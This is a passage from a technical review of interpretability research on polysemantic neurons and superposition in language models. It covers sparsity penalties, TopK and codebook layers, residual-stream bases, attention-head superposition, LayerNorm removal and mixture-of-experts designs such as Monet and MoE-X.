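where *h* is a neuron's activation, the mean covers all neurons, tokens and MLP layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One model had 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. The average token activated 911 neurons per layer without the penalty and fewer than 30 with a mild one. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it. The team wanted faster models, so it measured speed and accuracy and not what the neurons responded to.

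The penalty depends on the size of the activations rather than how many neurons are active. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves that neuron's contribution to the penalty. Weight decay limits this rescaling. The penalty also doesn't cap how many neurons a single token can activate. At the strongest setting, tokens activated fewer than one neuron per layer on average, but a small fraction still activated several hundred.

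A TopK function sets such a limit directly. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, an MLP layer computes

MLP(**x**) = *V* · TopK(ReLU(*W***x**))

so its output is a sum of at most *K* of the neurons' outgoing vectors. *TopK Language Models* instead applies the function to the residual stream, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 values after every layer except the last two. It phases the limit in gradually:

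**y** = α*f*(**x**) + (1 − α)TopK(*f*(**x**))

Here *f* is an ordinary activation function, and α falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) also removed differences in strength between active units. They inserted codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors called codes, into pretrained models and then trained the models further. A codebook replaces each activation vector with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. Each code is either on or off, so there are no faint activations that could carry mixed features. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss plus the squared difference between the original vector and its replacement. The second term adjusts only the codes.

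One test used an artificial language in which each text is a walk through 100 numbered states. When a code for a state was on, the text was in that state 97.1% of the time. The best single neuron, with its threshold set to detect the state as often as the code did, averaged 70.5%. Replacing the active codes in the MLP layers with those for another state shifted the model's predictions towards the states that can follow it. However, this model used only one code at a time in each codebook, and 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Using 128 codes at a time raised the share of valid transitions to 96%.

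Prediction was also clearly worse on real text. A model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on its attention heads and eight codes active in each, its loss was 2.74, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes did influence the output as expected. In a smaller model, turning on eight codes associated with dragons raised the share of stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%.

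Codebooks add readable units to a network without making its neurons monosemantic. Tamkin and colleagues placed them on the outputs of MLP layers and attention heads, so the neurons inside an MLP layer can stay mixed. In the artificial-language experiment, the examples that activated the neurons most strongly seemed to follow no consistent pattern, even where the codes were clear.

### One neuron for four contexts

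Language models minimize cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. To show how this loss can favour mixed neurons, Bricken and colleagues described a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and each determines a different next token.

Suppose the neuron is on only in context A. In that context, the model predicts the token with certainty, and the loss is zero. In the other three contexts, the neuron is off, so the model gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions.

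The model discards the difference between A and B to gain information about how both differ from the other contexts. This isn't superposition, in which the model would store A and B in overlapping directions and then separate them again.

The advantage grows with the number of contexts. If the neuron is on in *m* of *n* equally likely contexts, the average loss is

(*m*/*n*) ln *m* + (1 − *m*/*n*) ln(*n* − *m*)

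which is lowest when *m* is half of *n*. With 100 contexts and no neuron, the loss is 4.61. A neuron for one context lowers it to 4.55, while a neuron for 50 contexts lowers it to 3.91, an improvement about twelve times as large. A neuron for one rare context is almost always off, so it usually provides little information.

Allowing activations of different strengths doesn't solve the problem. A neuron could mix all four contexts by taking a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) in each, and suitable outgoing weights would then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

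The team's experiments with one active neuron at a time agreed with this reasoning, but its account gives no losses or interpretability scores, so it is hard to tell how mixed the neurons were or whether they were more interpretable than an ordinary model's.

### More neurons, other losses and broader concepts

Adding neurons weakens the argument. The table shows the lowest possible loss in the four-context example when each neuron is either on or off and more than one can be active at once.

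| Neurons | One context per neuron | Mixed neurons allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two mixed neurons can give each context a different activation pattern if one is on in A and B and the other is on in A and C. With three neurons, the monosemantic solution is just as good, and a penalty on activity can favour it because it produces an average of only 0.75 activations per context, compared with one for the two mixed neurons.

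A language model probably has far more contexts to distinguish than neurons. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely contexts and 1,000 neurons, and exactly one neuron is active at a time. The loss is 4.6 if each neuron covers 100 contexts, but 11.4 if 999 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the rest. By contrast, the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues usually had enough neurons for every feature.

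Allowing only one active neuron is also an extreme restriction. A layer of 8,192 neurons then has only 8,192 possible patterns of activity, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ when eight neurons are active. With eight, the layer can distinguish many more contexts by combining neurons, so it has less need to merge contexts. But the mixed pair in the table shows that combining neurons doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning.

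The preference for mixed neurons also depends on the loss. If the one-neuron model minimizes the squared error of its four predicted probabilities and the contexts are equally common, the average error is ½ whether the neuron is active only in A or in both A and B. If A is twice as common as each of the other contexts, the error is 0.40 for a neuron active only in A and 0.47 for one active in both, while cross-entropy is 0.66 in both cases. This agrees with the team's point that squared error can be neutral or even favour monosemantic neurons.

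But squared error does not prevent polysemanticity when neurons are scarce. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse layer of 8,192, using only squared error. They measured how active each sparse neuron was, on average, when a given neuron in the smaller layer was active. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. That figure probably overstates the number of separate meanings, because eight sparse neurons are active on each token and some may just tend to activate together. But one neuron is clear evidence of mixing, because it combined four seemingly unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promoted words for body parts and another that promoted expressions of time.

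A neuron that covers two contexts may also have one meaning if the contexts share a broader concept. Suppose A and B are both about pets and are followed by "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, while C and D are about traffic and are followed by "car" or "bus" with equal probability. A neuron for A and B gives a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible because the choice between the two words is random. A neuron for A alone gives 1.17. A neuron for A and C gives 1.39, no better than having no neuron.

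In this case, cross-entropy is lower for a broad neuron with a coherent meaning than for either a narrow neuron or one that mixes unrelated contexts. In the original example, cross-entropy is the same for every pair of contexts because all four lead to different tokens. The argument therefore shows that cross-entropy favours broad neurons, but whether they become polysemantic depends on which contexts they combine.

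Real neurons can be hard to classify for this reason. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to several languages other than English. They suggest that the languages share a neuron because they rarely occur together, but one could also describe the neuron as detecting non-English text. It's much harder to find a concept that unites citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer doesn't know the right concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined someone who doesn't understand entropy. This person notices that a quantity rises when two gases mix and in other situations, and concludes that it must be polysemantic.

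### Sparse activations in language models since 2025

Activation sparsity measures how often neurons are active, not how many different things activate them. If two neurons are never active together, one neuron could replace both without increasing the total activity, so neither an L1 penalty nor a TopK limit directly discourages merging them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the mild penalty, an average neuron is active on about 0.5% of tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text in the earlier study, so a neuron this sparse could respond to three unrelated topics of that frequency.

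Sparsity nevertheless seems to help in practice. Korznikov and colleagues trained their sparse model with ordinary cross-entropy, and its neurons still scored much better on interpretability than ordinary neurons. They also examined 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each. One responded to planning verbs, another to loud sounds, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

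This is better evidence than an automated score alone, because a description that names two meanings, such as "planning verbs or loud sounds", could still score well. But the sample is small. Even if 14% of the model's neurons were polysemantic, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 5% of the time. The model was also trained on simple children's stories, which probably contain far fewer concepts than ordinary text, so it is easier to give each concept its own neuron.

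The researchers trained 35 models and found that the loss was roughly

1.70 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of neurons per residual-stream dimension. By this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider compensates for it. Compared with an ordinary model of equal loss, however, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons. Very wide layers also wasted some of them. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 23% were almost never active.

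*TopK Language Models* reports a larger drop in performance on more varied text. The table compares its models by perplexity, where lower is better, and by accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1,024 | ARC-Easy, width 1,024 | Perplexity, width 2,048 | ARC-Easy, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 14.67 | 50.0% | 11.22 | 58.1% |
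| Ordinary, 24 layers | 11.76 | 56.3% | 9.33 | 64.1% |
| TopK, 24 layers | 14.96 | 30.5% | 11.63 | 32.6% |

The sparse models had higher perplexity than ordinary models with a third as many layers, and their ARC-Easy scores were not far above chance, though the paper describes the effect on performance as small. At equal depth, the increase in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.24 for the narrower model and 0.22 for the wider one.

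The evidence for cleaner units in these models is also indirect. One measure, token entropy, is low when a unit responds to few different tokens. It was about 9.4 in the early layers of the ordinary model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse ones. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to a unit responding evenly to about 12,000 tokens in the ordinary model and to between 400 and 1,100 in the sparse ones. The sparse models' units were more selective, but the hundreds of tokens a unit responds to can still include several unrelated groups.

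Semantic entropy, a second measure, is based on how much the similarities between a unit's preferred tokens vary. It fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. Because it doesn't reflect how high the similarities are, a set of equally unrelated words could also score low. Interventions provide more direct evidence. Increasing the activation of a single unit associated with work made the model write about power plants and engines, although the text became repetitive.

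*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) looks for single meanings in the connections between neurons. Its model has sparse activations and connections, called synapses, whose strengths change as it processes text. In a model trained on European Parliament transcripts, one synapse became active for currencies in both English and French, including "British Pound" and "livre sterling". A synapse can have one meaning even if the neurons it connects each have several. If one neuron responds to currencies and fishing and the other to currencies and elections, they will be active together mainly when the text concerns currencies. Selected examples of such synapses therefore don't show that the neurons are monosemantic.

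Even when neurons are made sparse, the rest of the network can still mix features. In the children's story model, each layer's 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so their outgoing vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a single meaning.

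## Mixed features outside the neurons: residual stream, attention and normalization

Most of the methods described so far constrain only MLP neurons, so the residual stream and attention heads can still mix features.

### Why constraints on neurons leave the residual stream free

Rotating the residual stream, and reversing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, doesn't change a model's predictions. Apart from small effects of LayerNorm, it doesn't change any neuron's input either, so a penalty on the neurons' activity stays the same. Such a penalty therefore doesn't push features to line up with the stream's axes.

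Rotating the residual stream to align features with its axes would not remove superposition, because a rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged. Even an ordinary MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so some superposition in the stream is hard to avoid even if every neuron is monosemantic.

### Axes that stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream dimensions in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens of text. This is surprising because a feature pointing in a random direction would contribute only about 1/36 (1/√1280)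 of its size to any one dimension.

The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If features point in random directions, the values in each token's vector should follow a bell curve. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random.

LayerNorm was one possible cause, because it treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. But the extreme values remained when the researchers replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Another possible cause was rounding error, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate dimensions. To test this, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers.

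| Rotation between stream and layers | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far above 3 | Same axes as the stream |
| The same one for all layers | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different one at every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All three models had practically the same loss, so a transformer doesn't need special axes in its residual stream to work well. The extreme values appeared along the axes in which the layers' weights are stored, and the effect was large only when all layers used the same axes. This suggested that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each weight. The researchers inferred this by elimination and didn't train a model with another algorithm. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam with stochastic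 gradient descent, a simpler algorithm that treats all directions alike. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

Having a few dozen prominent axes out of 1,280 doesn't make the residual stream readable one axis at a time. High kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but not that any of them carries a single feature. Changing the optimizer might remove the special axes, but the stream would still have to hold more features than it has dimensions.

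### Features spread across attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head computes how much to attend to that token and to each earlier one. It then copies information from the tokens it attends to into the current token's residual stream. The information it copies from a token depends only on that token, not on the current one.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* builds a toy model around this limitation. Small one-layer transformers had to learn rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head can't implement both rules, because it would attend to 0 in both cases and copy the same information. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

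Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* cast doubt on whether this was superposition by showing how two heads can solve the task. One head always attends to the current token and makes the prediction that would be right if 0 had appeared. The other head attends to 0 if it is there and does nothing. If 0 is absent, this head attends to the current token and cancels the prediction. Two heads can follow many rules without error this way, so the model may have learned an "if" condition rather than packed many features into too few heads. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a different task, in which the outputs of two heads reinforce each other only on the right answer.

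Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a model closer to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The researchers trained a model with only two heads to imitate five simulated heads. It arranged the five in a geometric pattern much like those that features form when they share dimensions. This happened when each simulated head's output weights were sparse, but generally not when they were dense, so sparsity seems to matter for heads as it does for neurons.

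There is good evidence that one attention head in a real language model can do several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. This head is polysemantic, but it does not necessarily involve superposition. Unlike a neuron, which can write in only one direction, a head can write in many, so it can keep the results of its jobs separate.

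The evidence that single features are spread across heads is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features that any combination of heads could carry. When each feature was limited to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. A more flexible replacement can always fit at least as well, so the evidence is the size of the difference.

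Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke the weights of a four-layer model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Yet Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads in a real language model. One reason is that no one knows what the true features are. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that a hard-to-interpret head may do several jobs or only part of one.

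This makes it hard to trace how a model uses attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". They broke each head's attention score between two tokens into interactions between the features at those tokens. Heads attended to "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. To confirm this, they suppressed the feature in the attention calculations of about 3–10% of the model's heads at once, and the model began to predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

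Superposition is one possible reason for having to change so many heads. Another is that heads in later layers may compensate when earlier ones stop attending to a token. When Kamath and colleagues kept the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They also don't expect these heads to play the same role in other texts, so a label based on one prompt can't be taken as a description of what a head does in general.

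### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

Neuron tests could also miss features at LayerNorm, which can amplify faint patterns after a softmax linear unit. Ordinary transformers apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and before the output. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) tested whether a trained model still needs it by replacing the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a constant. Replacing it everywhere at once ruined GPT-2 Small, but replacing it in one LayerNorm at a time while continuing to train worked. Compared with a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms, the loss rose from 2.97 to 3.00 on web text and from 2.85 to 2.90 on a more varied collection. Heimersheim estimated that a rise of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million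 parameters.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) instead removed the LayerNorms gradually and all at the same time, either including the final one or leaving it in place. The table shows the loss on web text after additional training.

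| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The loss rose by at most 0.07. Kanavalau and colleagues also phased out all but the last normalization while training small models from scratch, which raised the loss by 0.7–1.5%. But average loss hides some failures. On the varied collection, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had a median loss of 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, but it did so badly on a few unusual texts that its average loss was 130. All their models without LayerNorm were also overconfident.

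Removing LayerNorm may cause part of the overconfidence by disabling confidence neurons. These neurons affect all possible next words about equally and work mainly by changing the scale by which the final LayerNorm divides. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest ones raised the original model's loss but had no effect once LayerNorm was removed. LayerNorm can therefore carry information that would be missed by checking only which words a neuron promotes, but this information is about how certain the prediction is.

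These results make it unlikely that ordinary LayerNorm carries many hidden features that GPT-2 needs. Heimersheim notes that the standard deviation varies little between tokens, except at the start of a text and at markers between texts. Dividing by a nearly constant number can't amplify faint patterns much more on one token than on another.

The extra LayerNorm in SoLU models is a different case, as Heimersheim also notes. It follows a function that shrinks some patterns much more than others, so a constant would be a much poorer replacement. The GPT-2 experiments therefore don't show whether SoLU models could do without it, though the same gradual method could test this.

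Removing LayerNorm makes some analysis easier. In the original GPT-2 Small, a standard estimate of each attention head's direct effect on the output was off by about half on average, and without LayerNorm it was exact. But the model still predicts nearly as well with a residual stream of the same width, so it presumably has to store about as many features there and mix them about as much.

### Do cleaner neurons increase mixing elsewhere?

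Feature mixing in the residual stream and attention heads is evidence of relocation only if it increases as the neurons become more monosemantic. No one seems to have measured whether it does.

The closest observation comes from a one-layer model trained to have sparse activations, described in Anthropic's 2024 update. One rarely active neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of", and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model could still distinguish them by combining the neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream. Anthropic called this superposition between the neurons and the stream, and considered it worse than superposition among neurons because the stream is harder to interpret. But the update doesn't report how often this happens in an ordinary model, so it isn't clear that the sparsity caused it.

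The researchers then trained a model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. This severely reduced performance, and neurons were still polysemantic. One neuron activated weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". Because the stream could no longer resolve the ambiguity, the model used the difference in activation strength to predict the right continuation.

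Wider layers also write to the residual stream in more directions, which leaves less room for each. In the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, each of the 8,192 neurons in a layer gets on average at most 1/32 of a residual-stream dimension, by the capacity measure of Scherlis and colleagues. In a stream of the same width, each of the 1,024 neurons in a layer of the ordinary model with the same loss would get up to 1/4. But an ordinary neuron may write several features along one direction, so the stream could hold the same number of features in both models.

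A proper test would compare pairs of models with the same starting weights and data, one trained with the constraint and one without. The models in each pair should reach the same loss, because a constrained model that performs worse may represent fewer features. If the constrained model has an extra LayerNorm, the unconstrained model should have it too.

Researchers could then train identical sparse autoencoders on both residual streams and compare how much the features overlap when the reconstructions preserve the models' predictions equally well. Comparing individual axes isn't enough, because a rotation can change what each axis carries without changing the overlap. For attention, they could compare how many more active features a replacement layer needs when each feature may use only one head. They could also count how often a neuron's meaning is clear only from the residual stream.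 If these measures rise as the neurons become cleaner, mixing has increased outside the neurons. If they stay the same, there is no more mixing outside the neurons than in an ordinary transformer.

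## Mixtures of many small experts

Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of each layer on any token, which could let each part represent fewer things. The design is already common because it saves computation. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) noted that the ten highest-ranked language models with published architectures all used it. Other researchers have designed mixtures to be interpretable, often by using more, smaller experts. However, polysemanticity can also remain in the routing, because the router can send several unrelated kinds of token to the same expert.

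### How routing works

The experts together replace the single MLP layer. For a token with the residual-stream vector **x**, the router multiplies **x** by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into positive weights *g* that add up to 1. The chosen experts process **x**, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

**y** = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(**x**)

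Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The first two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the model skips the other two. Routers tend to use the same few experts for everything, so training usually includes a load-balancing penalty that pushes them to use all experts about equally.

As Elhage and colleagues argued, sharing neurons between features saves little computation if a network computes only the neurons it needs. Routing comes close to this, since an expert for text about cats needn't run on text about cars. But the router selects whole experts, so features in the same expert still compete for its neurons.

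### Superposition in toy experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea by dividing the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy model among several experts. Their main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The mixtures had 4, 10 or 20 experts with 5, 2 or 1 dimensions each, and used 1, 2 or 5 experts at a time. The researchers measured superposition by the number of features per dimension:

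(1/*k*) Σₑ *p*ₑ|*W*ₑ|²/*m*

Here |*W*ₑ|² is the sum of the squared weights in expert *e*, which approximates the number of features the expert represents. The expert has *m* dimensions, and *p*ₑ reflects how much the model uses it. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The ordinary model had the highest values, and they fell as the number of experts rose.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that superposition decreases as the share of active experts falls. But that share was between 20% and 25% in all three mixtures they compared, so the comparison shows only the effect of dividing a layer into more and smaller experts. In other experiments, they lowered the share by keeping one expert active and raising the total from one to two or three. Features then interfered less, and the sharp boundaries between ignored, shared and dedicated features disappeared. However, each added expert also added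 dimensions, so these networks had more room for features as well as sparser routing.

The measure may also exaggerate the trend. Dividing by *k* makes sense if *p*ₑ is the probability that the model uses an expert, because those probabilities add up to *k*. The paper equates this probability with the average routing weight, but routing weights add up to 1. If the researchers used routing weights, the division alone lowered the result by a factor of two with 10 experts and a factor of five with 20.

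The mixtures also had a higher loss than the ordinary model at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The ordinary model represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures represented about as many as they had dimensions. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore came from representing fewer features.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it has little interference, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Few features met even this standard in a larger test with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. These networks had one dimension per feature in total, but the average expert represented only 0.7 features without superposition, and 46% of experts represented none. This may be partly because a single expert has to reconstruct every feature present in its input, so several experts need to represent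 any feature that occurs in many combinations. The researchers show that a mixture could avoid superposition if it had one expert for every possible combination of features. With 100 features and three present at a time, this would take 161,700 experts.

### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts per layer, hoping each would specialize in one concept. Storing so many experts separately takes a lot of memory. For example, PEER, an earlier design whose experts are single neurons, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer to store a million experts with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

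Monet instead builds its experts from parts. In the horizontal version, a layer stores 512 bottom halves, which compute neuron activations, and 512 top halves, which turn activations into an output. Any bottom half *i* can combine with any top half *j*:

*E*ᵢⱼ(**x**) = *V*ⱼσ(*U*ᵢ**x** + **b**ᵢ) + **c**ⱼ

σ is the nonlinear function, and **b** and **c** are learned constants. Pairing the two kinds of half gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 1,024 stored halves. Doubling the number of halves quadruples the number of experts, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. The router scores the two kinds of half separately and multiplies their weights. A vertical version divides each expert into left and right halves instead.

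The table shows the models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens. The models were tested without worked examples. The Monet models have slightly more parameters than the dense ones.

| Parameters, dense and Monet | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 and 850 million | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
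| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The vertical version scored within about one percentage point of the dense model here, and within two when the prompt included five worked examples. By comparison, inserting sparse autoencoders into Google's Gemma 2 2B lowered its average score from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which activations they replaced.

The evidence that individual experts are monosemantic consists mainly of lists of the tokens with the highest routing weights for selected experts. One expert's list contains names of US states, and another's contains words such as "Bayesian". But some lists don't fit their labels well. The expert for "Chemical Compounds" also responds to formulations called F1 and F2, so it may detect letters followed by numbers. In seven of the ten examples for the "Bay Areas" expert, the token is "Water", mostly in names such as "San Diego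 County Water Authority". As with neurons, such lists can't rule out that an expert responds to other meanings at lower weights.

Park and colleagues also tested whether removing experts removes knowledge. They assigned an expert to one of 14 academic domains if the router used it at least twice as much for that domain as for any other, then deleted each domain's experts in turn. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the target domain and 0.2 points in the others. The drop was 5.5 points in chemistry but only 0.8 in law.

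These drops are selective but incomplete. Monet models of this size scored about 34–35% on the same benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, so the deletions removed a little over a quarter of the performance above chance. The other models were also tested differently. Park and colleagues removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons per domain but only 2.2% of Monet's experts. In OLMoE, an ordinary mixture, no expert met the criterion, so they removed the most active one.

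Results were clearer for programming languages. Deleting the experts for one language lowered the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language, and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points in five others. This is good evidence that knowledge of different languages is partly separate, but an expert used only for Python could still respond to several unrelated things within Python.

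The shared halves also make it unlikely that Monet's neurons are as specialized as its experts. Each bottom half belongs to 512 experts, and its neurons have the same activations whichever top half follows. If those experts have unrelated meanings, the neurons they share are polysemantic, and only the combination of two routing choices has a single meaning. The router also can't activate two experts that have different top and bottom halves without activating the other two combinations of those halves.

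### MoE-X: sparse neurons inside the experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one wide MLP layer in which each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. For example, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active when the router chooses two experts.

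In an ordinary mixture, almost all neurons in the chosen experts are active. MoE-X, the team's design, uses ReLU to set many of them to zero, and its router favours experts that will have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would waste computation, so the router estimates the number. If an expert's weights follow a bell curve, the inputs to its neurons do too, and the expected share of active neurons is

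Φ(*μ*/*s*)

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of those inputs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with a low *μ*/*s* therefore gets a high score. With ReLU and an ordinary router, about 313 neurons were active on average. The new router reduced this to 166.

The researchers trained models on written records of chess games, where they knew the position of every piece. This gave them 768 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a white knight is on a particular square. Coverage averages the F1 scores of the neurons that best detect each property. F1 combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the whole board from neurons that are at least 95% precise for some property. Higher is better for both. All models in the table use about the same number of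 parameters per token.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from using an ordinary mixture. ReLU produced most of the further gain in reconstruction, and the new router added little. Monet scored below the ordinary dense model. However, this test examined Monet's neurons, whereas Park and colleagues claim that its composed experts are monosemantic. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet and PEER do poorly because their routers score experts in interdependent groups.

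Reconstruction penalizes some polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds equally to two unrelated properties can't be 95% precise for either. But neurons that fail don't contribute to the score, so a network can score well with many polysemantic neurons. A high threshold can also exclude a neuron's weak activations from the test. The Switch and MoE-X models have four times as many neurons as the dense model, so they have more candidates for each property.

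MoE-X also benefited from starting its training with the weights of a finished dense model. When trained from scratch, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, while a dense model trained for longer scored 0.377 and 0.674. Yang and colleagues consider training from scratch unfair to mixtures because each expert receives only some of the tokens. Even so, MoE-X's large advantage in reconstruction depended on the dense starting weights.

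On ordinary text, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense model in the style of GPT-2 and 31.6 for the dense model with a sparse autoencoder inserted. The comparison was not equal, because MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and the dense model used 124 million. To test interpretability, researchers had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and try to use the descriptions to recognize text that activated them. The test examples came equally from ten levels of activation. The small MoE-X model's neurons scored about as well as the autoencoder's features, and a larger MoE-X model's scored better.

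### Neurons in ordinary mixtures

Mixtures built only for efficiency may already have cleaner neurons than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 dense and mixture models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and code elements. Classifiers were trained to recognize each concept from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixtures, the best single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while in dense models it was usually much worse. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that used seven times as many parameters per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts at a time, also did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

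The method favours mixtures, however. Herbst and colleagues took the best layer of each dense model but the best expert in any layer of each mixture, so a mixture with 64 experts per layer gets 64 times as many chances as a dense model with the same number of layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. A high score may therefore reflect the router's sorting, the same problem that *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* found in its study of mixture models. A neuron that responds to one of the 58 concepts may also respond to something that wasn't tested.

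### Expert, neuron or routing decision

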